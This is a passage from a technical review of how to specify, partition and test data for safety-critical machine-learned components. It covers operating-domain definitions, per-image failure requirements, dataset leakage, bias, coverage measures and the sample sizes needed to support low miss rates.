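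An incomplete list causes problems too. Werner and colleagues compare their 16 parameters for the horizontal component with an earlier domain for the same task, which had six. The shorter list omits aircraft type, so a developer could fill the training data with helicopters, which manoeuvre differently, and still comply. A runtime monitor based on that list wouldn't flag a helicopter either.

A table of ranges can't express a condition such as "under visual flight rules, only these speeds apply", so it has to allow every combination of the listed values. It also can't describe how conditions change over time. The people who write it may define conditions in different terms from those that affect the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that limits set for a system don't always match limits in the data. For example, the shuttle's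 domain might require visibility of at least 200 metres, but a dirty lens can produce foggy images on a clear day.

### How often each condition occurs

Ranges alone are not enough, because a component's failure rate depends on how often it meets each condition. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why. Because a frozen model is deterministic, its mistakes are not random. What varies is which inputs turn up. Pai therefore defines the model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong:

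> P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right.

Suppose the shuttle's detector never misses by day and misses 1 encounter in 100 at night. If 1% of encounters happen at night, it misses 1 in 10,000 overall and meets its target. If the campus then extends its evening service and 20% of encounters happen at night, the detector misses 20 in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed and every input is still inside the permitted ranges.

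EASA expects developers to state a distribution for each parameter, meaning how often its different values occur. Werner and colleagues criticise the six-parameter domain for omitting distributions, but their own tables give them only for parameters with a single fixed value. They intend developers to fill in the rest after collecting the data. Developers then can't use these distributions to check whether the dataset is representative, because they copied them from that same dataset.

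A better approach is to set the target distribution from a separate source. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) recommend using representative real-world data first, then data from a reference simulation, then an assumption with a physical justification, and then expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they recommend flagging the parameter as undefined. EASA sets no numerical limit on how far the data may depart from the target, so developers have to justify their own limit.

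Stefani and colleagues check one parameter at a time, so their check can miss that a dataset with the right amount of rain and the right amount of darkness has no rainy nights. The same group addresses coverage of parameter combinations in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026).

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose the shuttle's camera takes ten pictures a second and each encounter lasts three seconds. With one encounter in ten hours, only about 1 picture in 12,000 shows an obstacle in the shuttle's path. A detector that never reported an obstacle would be right in more than 99.99% of pictures but would miss every obstacle.

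Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph speed sign, which is much more dangerous to misread as 70 than as 30. For the shuttle, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually just jolts the passengers. But false alarms can happen at any moment of driving, so they have many more chances to occur than misses do. They therefore need a limit per hour, while misses need a limit per encounter.

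Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 needless hard stops injures a passenger, and that the tolerable rate for such injuries is one per million hours. The shuttle may then make one needless hard stop per 1,000 hours, or one per 36 million pictures. A single accuracy figure can't express both this limit and the limit on misses.

Requirements should also be based on whether a detector finds a person in time, rather than on how many pictures it misses them in. A detector that misses a person in one picture may find them in the next, a tenth of a second later, with no effect on safety. Engineers still want a figure per picture, because that is what they measure during training, so they need a way to convert one measure into the other.

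### A worked case from aviation

Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a numerical requirement per image for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew when it finds one. Pai covers only the warning, not automatic braking. Because the pilots are also looking for the signs, the safety analysis rates loss or malfunction of the warning as minor, with an allowed probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree, which shows how part failures combine into system failures, allocates a share of this to the learned component. The component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

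The number of pictures the detector examines before it has to decide depends on the time available. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of three seconds and needs about 20 metres more to stop. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector to examine 12 pictures.

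Conventional code then confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 pictures contain a detection. The component therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one picture and each picture is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

> P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 pictures are misses. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires the detector to miss at most 10% of pictures, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A detector that misses one picture in ten can therefore meet the limit if misses are independent.

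Pai adapted a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, who allowed misses in 19% of pictures and required only 5 detections. They used the Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified here. Under the binomial formula, their figures give a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the limit.

The assumption that misses are independent is the weak point, because successive pictures show the same sign from nearly the same place. A detector that misses a faded sign once will probably miss it again. Suppose it misses every picture of 1 sign in 100 and about 9% of the pictures of all other signs. Its average miss rate is still 10%, as required, but it fails to confirm about 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

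Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent, but uses the assumption of independence only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on real sequences of pictures. This is reasonable as long as the limit per taxi operation remains a separate requirement. A team that checked only the 10% figure could approve the detector that misses faded signs.

The case is also simpler than a real airport. Pai assumes that the camera works and that no other objects look like the signs. Pai also leaves false alarms for future work, and notes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. False alarms are one reason to require several detections. If the detector reported a nonexistent sign in 1% of pictures at random, a rule that needed only one detection would raise a false alarm in about 11% of 12-picture sequences, while a rule that needed six would almost never raise one. But these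 errors can also be correlated, since the detector could mistake a red poster for a sign in every picture.

### Writing the performance and robustness requirements

In its second stage, AMLAS turns the requirement on the component into requirements on the model, which must always cover both performance and robustness. Performance is how well the model does its task by some measure. Robustness is how well it performs on inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it. The differences may come from the surroundings, such as a flooded road, or from the system, such as a failed sensor.

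Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. The performance requirements include locating a feature to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. To meet the robustness requirements, the model must work throughout the defined range of lighting and whatever a person's pose. The format is useful, but the guidance doesn't derive the 0.93 from a hazard, and it uses accuracy, which has the problems described above. Five pixels also corresponds to a much larger physical distance for a person far away than for one nearby.

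For the shuttle, the requirements could read:

> Within the operational design domain, the component shall miss an obstacle in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters, where a miss means failing to give a usable report of the obstacle while the shuttle can still stop. Requests for hard braking with no obstacle in the shuttle's path shall occur no more than once in 1,000 hours. The component shall meet both limits separately in daylight, under street lighting and in rain, and the limit on misses separately for people who are standing, sitting and lying down.

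The third requirement prevents good results in easy conditions from hiding bad ones in hard conditions. It requires more testing, because each condition needs enough test encounters of its own. A team could allow more misses in rare conditions, but it would have to redo the hazard calculation to show that the total stayed within the limit.

Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, add a check for gaps. Each requirement on the component should lead to at least one requirement on the model or the data. If developers have to add a requirement of their own, they should report it to the people responsible for the system's safety. For instance, the shuttle's software team might decide that the detector needs a camera heater in winter, and they would have to report this for the heater to be fitted.

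The requirements also need validation. AMLAS suggests expert review, or a simulation of a system that meets the requirements exactly. For the shuttle, engineers could simulate a detector that misses as many encounters as the limit allows and count the collisions. If they concentrated the detector's misses in fog, they would see the problem with the laser scanner before anyone trained a model.

### Components that learn by trial and error

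In reinforcement learning, a model learns by choosing actions and receiving rewards, usually in a simulator. AMLAS doesn't directly fit this kind of learning, so Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They left the first stage unchanged, which supports the claim that allocation doesn't depend on the technology.

The second stage changes more. A tester can mark a detector's single answer right or wrong, but a model that steers a vehicle can make a series of moves that each look sensible and still end up trapped. Imrie and colleagues therefore set requirements for whole journeys. Their simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, and it may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Because the model controls the vehicle completely, these requirements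 apply to both. In the data stage, plans for training and testing replace the fixed datasets.

Another of their requirements, that the vehicle must avoid hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1", is ambiguous. It presumably means that at most 10% of missions may end in a collision, but it could also mean that only 10% have to avoid one. The wording "The vehicle shall collide with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions" removes the ambiguity.

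### What published work provides

Few published methods show the full derivation of a numerical requirement from a hazard. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature and found little work that derives safety requirements for these components systematically and keeps them traceable to the system's safety requirements. They include AMLAS in this criticism, although Hawkins is its lead author. They say it explains what developers need to demonstrate, but not in detail how to write the requirements or judge whether they are good enough.

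Many of the methods in the survey rely on partial specification, in which developers write down what they can and leave the rest undefined. For example, nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, but a developer can describe a body as a set of jointed limbs and require the detector to find it. People also struggle to apply undefined concepts consistently. In one experiment described in the survey, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

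Shahbeigi and Hawkins also found no agreed definition of robustness. Some researchers study noise in images and others study deliberate attacks, but few relate either to the system's operating conditions. Under one proposal, a component should recognise an object in a distorted image whenever a human driver still can. Testers can measure this, but the standard is too low for conditions in which human drivers often crash. Pai instead treats a lack of robustness as a sign of badly defined operating conditions. A requirement that states the variation and the permitted error rate avoids the dispute, because a tester can check it under any definition of robustness.

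Safety metrics were another weakness. Recall, the share of real obstacles that a detector finds, is a better measure of safety than accuracy, but according to the survey, high recall alone doesn't make a component safe. A detector could find 99.99% of obstacles, but most of those it misses could be children, or obstacles in fog that also makes the laser scanner fail.

The survey found few practical solutions for traceability. One method it describes links six kinds of model in a matrix but doesn't explain why the linked items belong together. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend satisfaction arguments, which explain in writing why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. For the shuttle, the argument would record the encounter rate, the scanner's failure rate and the evidence that the two devices fail independently. If the operator later fitted a cheaper scanner that failed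 once in 20 demands, an engineer could see from the argument that the detector's limit had to fall from 1 miss in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 50,000.

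## Specifying, separating and checking the data

To check a limit such as 1 missed obstacle in 10,000 encounters, testers need encounters that the model was not trained on. Developers use data both to train a learned component and to show that it behaves well enough, so a mistake in the data can make the component worse and also hide the damage. The first two areas of Williams's framework, data partitioning and bias, address this risk.

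### What each partition is for

Developers use training and tuning data to build a model, and the test set only to measure the finished model. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024), which European space agencies and industry wrote to guide space projects, recommends using the test set only once, on the best candidate model.

Reusing a test set to choose between models makes the reported performance unreliable, because picking the best result partly rewards luck. For example, a team might test twenty models on the same 100 obstacles, when each model would find 90% of obstacles in the long run. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of them will probably find about 95, and the team will report 95% for a 90% detector. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that repeated scoring may still lead a team to the right model, even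 though the reported performance is unreliable. That might be good enough for a competition, but a safety argument depends on the reported performance being accurate.

ECSS gives common splits of 80% training, 10% tuning and 10% testing for datasets under 10,000 samples, and 98%, 1% and 1% for those above a million. Percentages are a poor basis for a safety requirement because they don't determine the number of independent cases in the test set, which is what matters. One per cent of a million video frames is 10,000, but at ten frames a second they could all come from about 17 minutes of driving.

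For small datasets, ECSS suggests cross-validation. Developers divide the data into, say, five parts and train five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. This uses every example for both training and testing, but the product usually contains a sixth model, trained on all the data, that cross-validation did not test.

### How leakage happens

Leakage means that information about the test data gets into training. Sometimes the same file is in both sets, but more often the sets contain different files that show the same thing. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Because a car's camera takes many images a second, most of the validation images will then be nearly identical to a training image, showing, for example, the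 same pedestrian in almost the same pose.

Medical scans have the same problem, since one scan produces many slices. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes a public brain-tumour dataset with 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, or about 13 each. If developers put a random 20% of slices in the test set, the chance that none of a typical patient's other 12 slices are in the training set is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion, for any given test slice. The paper also traced 201 of the 1,600 test images in a repackaged collection to this dataset, and 192 of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

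Datasets meant to be separate can overlap at several levels. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes overlap between patches of one tissue slide, slides from one patient, and patients from one institution. Driving recordings can also overlap, as when two cars film the same street on different days.

| Sector | Always keep together | Also keep together if the component must work in new places |
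|---|---|---|
| Aviation | All images from one flight | All flights to one airport |
| Road vehicles | All images from one drive | All drives through one area |
| Medicine | All images of one patient | All patients of one hospital |

Whether the last column applies depends on the use. A shuttle that will only run on one campus can benefit from having learned the layout, and a test on another campus would measure an ability it doesn't need. But a carmaker sells to people who live on streets where it never collected data, so its test streets have to be new to the model.

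### How much leakage inflates results

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how using the same places in training and test data affects scores on NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path. NAVSIM scores each plan out of 100 for things like staying on the road and avoiding collisions. In the standard split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Their new split, drawn by area, reduced this to 0.2%. They trained one version of each model on each split and compared the versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the standard-split version had usually trained on other drives through the same places.

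The three models that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so differences between the two training sets may explain part of the other models' drop. For the worst-affected model, the share of scenes that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, so the standard split revealed only about half of its complete failures.

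The best evidence that the models had memorised places is where the losses occurred. For the same model, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the standard split even drew roads that the cameras could not see.

The comparison has to use the same test scenes for both versions. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on the test set from its own split, the models with sensors lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points, because the two sets contain different scenes. A team that re-splits its data and sees a small drop could wrongly conclude that it had no leakage.

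In an earlier study, Löwens and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data and found no drop in one model's scores on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. They concluded that memorised locations were an unlikely explanation for good scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the exercise with two other models on recorded scenes and found large drops in Pittsburgh, but they did not test whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes.

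Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, ran a similar comparison on the 3,064 brain slices. They trained four networks under two splits with the same sizes and mix of tumours, one that kept training and test patients separate and one that let them overlap. Accuracy, averaged over the three tumour types, was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher when patients overlapped. For one network, overlap cut the measured error rate by more than two-thirds, from 6.1% to 1.8%. That network's stated confidence also looked more trustworthy, because its average gap from actual accuracy fell from 3.2 percentage points to 0.3.

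Li and Oluwadare cannot say whether the networks learned a patient's anatomy or the scanner's settings. A hospital that buys such a product may have both new patients and a different scanner, so it should not rely on the higher figure, whichever the networks learned.

Other studies found much larger effects. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites work by Yağış and colleagues in which random splitting of brain slices inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The effect varies too much for a team to correct a leaky result by subtracting a standard amount, so the team has to split the data properly, retrain and test again.

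### Requirements that keep the partitions apart

The requirements below are for a pedestrian detector in a car sold in many cities. The distance is invented.

1. Splitting by source: "The developer shall assign data to partitions by whole drive and by area before training begins. No test scene shall lie within 50 metres of a training or tuning scene."
2. Frozen test set: "The developer shall fix the test set before the first training run and run only the final model on it. If the model fails, the developer shall record the result and obtain a new test set before testing again."
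3. Access control: "An independent team shall hold the test set. The developers shall not see its images or labels before the final test."
4. Provenance: "For every file, the developer shall record the vehicle, sensor, date, route, owner, licence and all later processing."
5. Version records: "The developer shall be able to recreate the exact partitions behind any released model."

None of these requirements depends on the type of model. The second is expensive because every failed test uses up a test set, so teams will be tempted to fix the few failures they saw and rerun the same test. A company can prepare by collecting several test sets at the start and keeping the spare ones sealed.

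The first requirement must also cover data collected later. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers collect scenes where a system made mistakes on the road, relabel them and retrain the model on them. Footage recorded when a customer drives through a test area must stay out of training.

An auditor can check the 50-metre rule by computing distances from recorded positions. A search for duplicate files gives weaker evidence of separation. Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates among their slices, but patient overlap raised the scores.

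Splitting by source also requires reliable source records. In the same dataset, ignoring a final letter merges 42 of the 233 patient numbers into 18 groups. The dataset's author advised treating the numbers as different people, but Li and Oluwadare had no hospital records to confirm this.

When the records are missing, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes deliberately adding some test data to the training set and measuring how much the score rises. The rise should be large if the original split was clean, and a rise of 5% or less suggests that the split already had leakage. The evidence comes from one driving dataset, so the method is better for flagging possible leakage than for ruling it out.

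### Completeness, representativeness and label quality

A dataset with fully separate partitions can still be unsuitable for its intended use. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a research project that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out for the regulator. Under the EASA definitions it uses, a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those of the inputs in real use.

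A random sample of 1,000 drives may be representative yet contain no snow, which makes it incomplete. A dataset with equal amounts of day and night driving is complete in that respect, but not representative if 90% of driving happens by day.

| Property | Measurable check (limits invented) |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Every listed combination of conditions has at least 200 independent examples |
| Representativeness | The share of each condition differs from its target by no more than 5 percentage points in total |
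| Label quality | Experts relabel 2,000 random cases and find errors in no more than 1% |

For the second check, a tester adds up the absolute differences between actual and target shares and halves the total. In NAVSIM's standard split, Las Vegas supplies 73.9% of training scenes but 33.5% of test scenes, while Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh together supply 26.1% and 66.5%. The result is about 40 percentage points, so about 40% of the training scenes would have to come from a different city to match the test set.

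The project tried several checks of this kind on aviation data and often had trouble finding a reference figure to compare against. In recordings for a system that transcribes air traffic control speech, women supplied 25% of the samples. The reference figure for women was 4.9% of all pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians, so the dataset was rated inadequate. The team could not finish the assessment for accents because it found no reference figure.

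For a collision-avoidance system, they divided distances between aircraft into risk classes using arbitrary limits, and about 95% of the data fell into the "safe" class. They attributed this imbalance to the class limits, not the data. In their view, experts have to combine several methods, and an absolute measure of completeness or representativeness "remains an open challenge".

Real data can be unrepresentative of the conditions in which a component will be used. For example, pictures of Las Vegas represent a Norwegian winter poorly. The ECSS handbook therefore goes too far in saying that the representativeness of real data "is not questioned", although it adds that real data may be unfit for a particular application.

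ECSS advises precise written rules for labelling, close work with experts in the field and extra checks on labels from volunteers. Label errors also limit what a test can show. In a test of 10,000 encounters, a 1% error rate means about 100 wrong labels, while the shuttle's detector may miss only one obstacle. Testers therefore have to re-examine every apparent miss. They also need a second source, such as a laser scanner, to find people whom both the detector and the labeller overlooked.

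Software can flag labels as suspicious when they conflict with a model's high-confidence predictions. The EASA project tried this on pictures of aircraft damage, and the tool flagged three labels. All three were correct, and the model had missed some of the damage. The pictures came from the model's training set, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool works on new data.

### Two problems called bias

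Statistical bias is a systematic difference between a measured figure and the true one. If a detector is worse at night and its test set has too few night scenes, the measured miss rate will be too low. Unequal performance means the component works worse for some people or in some conditions. A dataset can match the population exactly and still contain so few wheelchair users that the model never learns to detect them. The EASA project also notes that representative data can still reveal unfair biases.

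The remedies can conflict. To train and test a system properly on wheelchair users, developers need more examples of them than a random sample would contain, which makes the dataset less representative. Similarly, cutting the recordings of women's voices to 4.9% would satisfy the check but leave fewer recordings to test whether the system understands women.

When the mix of groups in a test set differs from real use, developers can test each group separately and weight the results by how common each group is in real use. For example, if a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, and a fifth of encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

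An average score can hide a large drop in one part of the test data. When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data, two models lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. Pittsburgh supplies a fifth of the test scenes, so the drop there lowers the average by only about 2 points. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points on Pittsburgh scenes, which suggests that unfamiliar streets were not the only cause.

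A requirement for the pedestrian detector could therefore read:

> For each group of people and each condition named in the hazard analysis, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the share of pedestrians detected in time shall be at least 90%. Each pedestrian shall count once.

This is an additional check for large shortfalls, and the much stricter limit from the hazard analysis still applies. If a group fails, developers can collect more data or change the training. The EASA project also suggests narrowing the operational design domain, which can work for fog but not for children, because a carmaker cannot keep them off the road.

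### What a small group can show

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for a measured share. For a share *p* among *n* independent cases, its ends are:

> (p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Suppose a skin-cancer detector finds 90 of 100 tumours on dark skin. The formula gives about 83% to 94%, so the test cannot rule out that the detector misses one tumour in six. Larger groups narrow the range slowly:

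| Found | Positive cases | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 90 | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Small groups also make comparisons hard. If the same detector finds 95 of 100 tumours on light skin, the confidence interval is 89% to 98%, which overlaps the interval for dark skin. The five-point gap could be real or due to chance, so a manufacturer should not describe this result as showing equal performance.

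The number of cases needed in each group depends on how far the detector exceeds the required detection rate. To show that it meets the 90% requirement above, a detector that finds 95% of a group needs about 140 cases, and one that finds 92% needs nearly 900. Showing a miss rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of encounters per group.

The formula assumes independent cases, so the number of images can overstate the sample size. Fifty pictures of one child count as one case or little more. Poh and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole drives, and Li and Oluwadare by resampling patients.

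Real projects can have far less data than this. In the EASA project's aircraft-damage data, the test set for lightning strikes had three images. If each showed one strike and the model found all three, the interval would run from 44% to 100%.

### When synthetic data help

Real data may be impossible to collect for rare groups and dangerous situations, such as children running in front of cars in fog. Abbaspour and colleagues note that synthetic data can supply rare or hazardous scenes in large quantities, and a simulator also records exactly where each object is, so labels take little work to produce and are mostly correct.

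The ECSS handbook distinguishes simulated or synthetic data from augmented data, which are altered copies of real examples. It allows augmented data in the training and tuning sets but never in the test set. Altering copies can vary the lighting or angle, but it adds no new cases. The EASA project had 28 lightning images for training and augmented them heavily. The augmented data filled a plot much more evenly, but the model could still learn only from the strikes in the original photographs.

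NASA expects projects to check synthetic data for representativeness, bias, leakage, compatibility with real conditions and artefacts that a model might learn. For example, a model could learn to detect the smooth skin of computer-generated pedestrians. Leakage can occur if developers build synthetic training scenes from real test scenes.

What developers must show depends on how they use the data. For training, it is enough that the final model passes the test on real data, since bad synthetic data would show up as poor results. For testing, they need evidence that the detector behaves the same way in both worlds:

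> The developer shall recreate at least 300 real scenes in the simulator, spread across all lighting and weather conditions in the operational design domain. The component shall give the same result, detected or missed, on the real and simulated versions of at least 95% of these scenes. The developer shall report synthetic and real test results separately.

The 300 scenes should include many that the detector misses. If the detector rarely fails on them, even a simulator that makes every pedestrian easy to see will agree with the real results almost every time. Agreement on ordinary scenes still does not prove agreement on dangerous ones, for which there are no real pictures to compare, though tests with dummies on a closed track can supply a few.

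## Deciding what to test and how much testing is enough

Even a test set that is completely separate from the training data may leave out the conditions in which the component fails, or contain too few cases to support the claimed miss rate. Test coverage, the third area of Williams's framework, refers only to the first problem, but a safety argument has to address both.

### Covering the code

Structural coverage can show that tests of conventional brake software never ran the branch for wet roads. A neural network has no such branch and can reach full coverage on a single picture, so coverage is a poor measure of which conditions the tests include.

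Line coverage is still useful for the ordinary code around the model. For example, it can show that no test has run the function that brightens night images.

### Covering the neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative to line coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons (its small calculating units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the neural-network version of statement coverage, which counts the program statements that the tests run. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish between test sets, which line coverage usually can't.

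Higher coverage doesn't reliably mean a better test. Early studies credited high coverage with exposing many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tools more likely found those faults because they were searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that increasing coverage made the tests detect fewer defects and made their inputs look less natural.

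*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirmed that coverage-driven testing was less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate the change to an input that most increases the error. However, coverage-driven testing found defects that retraining with gradient-based examples did not repair. It may therefore be useful for finding bugs, even though the coverage figure is poor evidence that few bugs remain.

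*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that coverage measures often correlate only weakly with error detection. The evidence is also narrow, since 64 of the studies it covers used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while nine used a driving dataset from Udacity. Results on digits may not carry over to a pedestrian detector, so a developer who wants to use neuron coverage as safety evidence for such a detector would have to show that it works in that setting.

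Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, published in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this figure can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. The inventors suggest ignoring any input that doesn't raise the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it fell by up to 10.42% in experiments by Kim and colleagues. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't tell from its value when to stop testing.

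All of these measures need a network with neurons, so they can't appear in an algorithm-agnostic requirement. Mutation testing is easier to adapt. Testers damage the component in different ways, run the test set on each damaged version, and count how many versions the test set detects. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers the main measures under one interface, because practitioners find the separate research programs hard to use. The tool includes two forms of mutation testing, one of which introduces faults before training. A carmaker could remove all night pictures from the training data, retrain the detector and check whether the test results get worse. If they don't, the test set has a gap, whatever type of model the carmaker uses.

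### Covering the operating conditions

A more direct approach is to divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions and check that the tests include each one. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Stefani and colleagues at DLR worked through this for VerticalCAS, a neural-network system that gives pilots vertical collision-avoidance advice. They divided each input into bins:

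| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 |

Multiplying the bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers then treated the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed as one bin each, which reduced the total to 192,000.

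Next, they removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict. With the other aircraft flying level, the height difference can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and a near-collision means coming within 100 feet. An aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below ten seconds before closest approach therefore cannot come that close. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, of which 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2,001, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The list of missing combinations is more useful, because developers can turn it into new tests.

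Every reduction needs a justification, and some of the justifications are weaker than others. The limit on height follows from physics. But the first step, which removed 99.7% of the combinations, held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed because the simulations did. Even full coverage would therefore not show how the component behaves when the other aircraft climbs or descends. Removing combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, because a faulty component could tell a pilot who is safely descending to climb back towards the other aircraft. A team using the method should keep any combination that the component's own advice could make dangerous.

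Coverage also doesn't show that the data have realistic proportions. In their study of data distributions, Stefani and colleagues found that simulation data filled about 90% of the bins for relative height, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of the aircraft's own height, much more concentrated than in the target distribution. The match failed on one statistical measure but was good on another, so a developer should choose the measure and its limit before seeing the data. The chi-squared test didn't help because, with so many rows, it rejected even data that closely matched the target.

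A bin counts as covered once a single data point falls in it. Stefani and colleagues call this coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a component can be tested in a region without behaving correctly there. Passing one test is very weak evidence, because a component that fails 95% of the time in some condition still has a 5% chance of passing.

### How many tests support a miss rate

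If a detector misses a share *p* of encounters, it gets through one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent encounters with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want a detector that only just breaks the limit to have a small chance, α, of passing by luck. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives the number of encounters they need:

> n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The shuttle's limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters makes *p* 0.0001, and 95% confidence makes α 0.05. This gives an *n* of 29,956, or about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At this confidence level, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p* when *p* is small.

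A single miss fails this test, and even a good detector will sometimes miss. Testers can allow some misses if they run more encounters:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |

A detector twice as good as required will therefore usually fail the shortest test. Developers who want a reasonable chance of passing must either exceed the requirement by a large margin or run a longer test.

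Teams also have to choose the test plan in advance. Suppose a team starts with the zero-miss test and, after each miss, extends it to the length that allows one more miss, up to three. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

The shuttle meets an obstacle once every ten hours, so 30,000 encounters take 300,000 hours of ordinary driving. Twenty shuttles running day and night would need about 20 months, which is expensive but possible. For a limit of one in a billion, the formula gives about 3 billion tests. If each test is an hour of flight, one aircraft would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years.

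### What can invalidate the calculation

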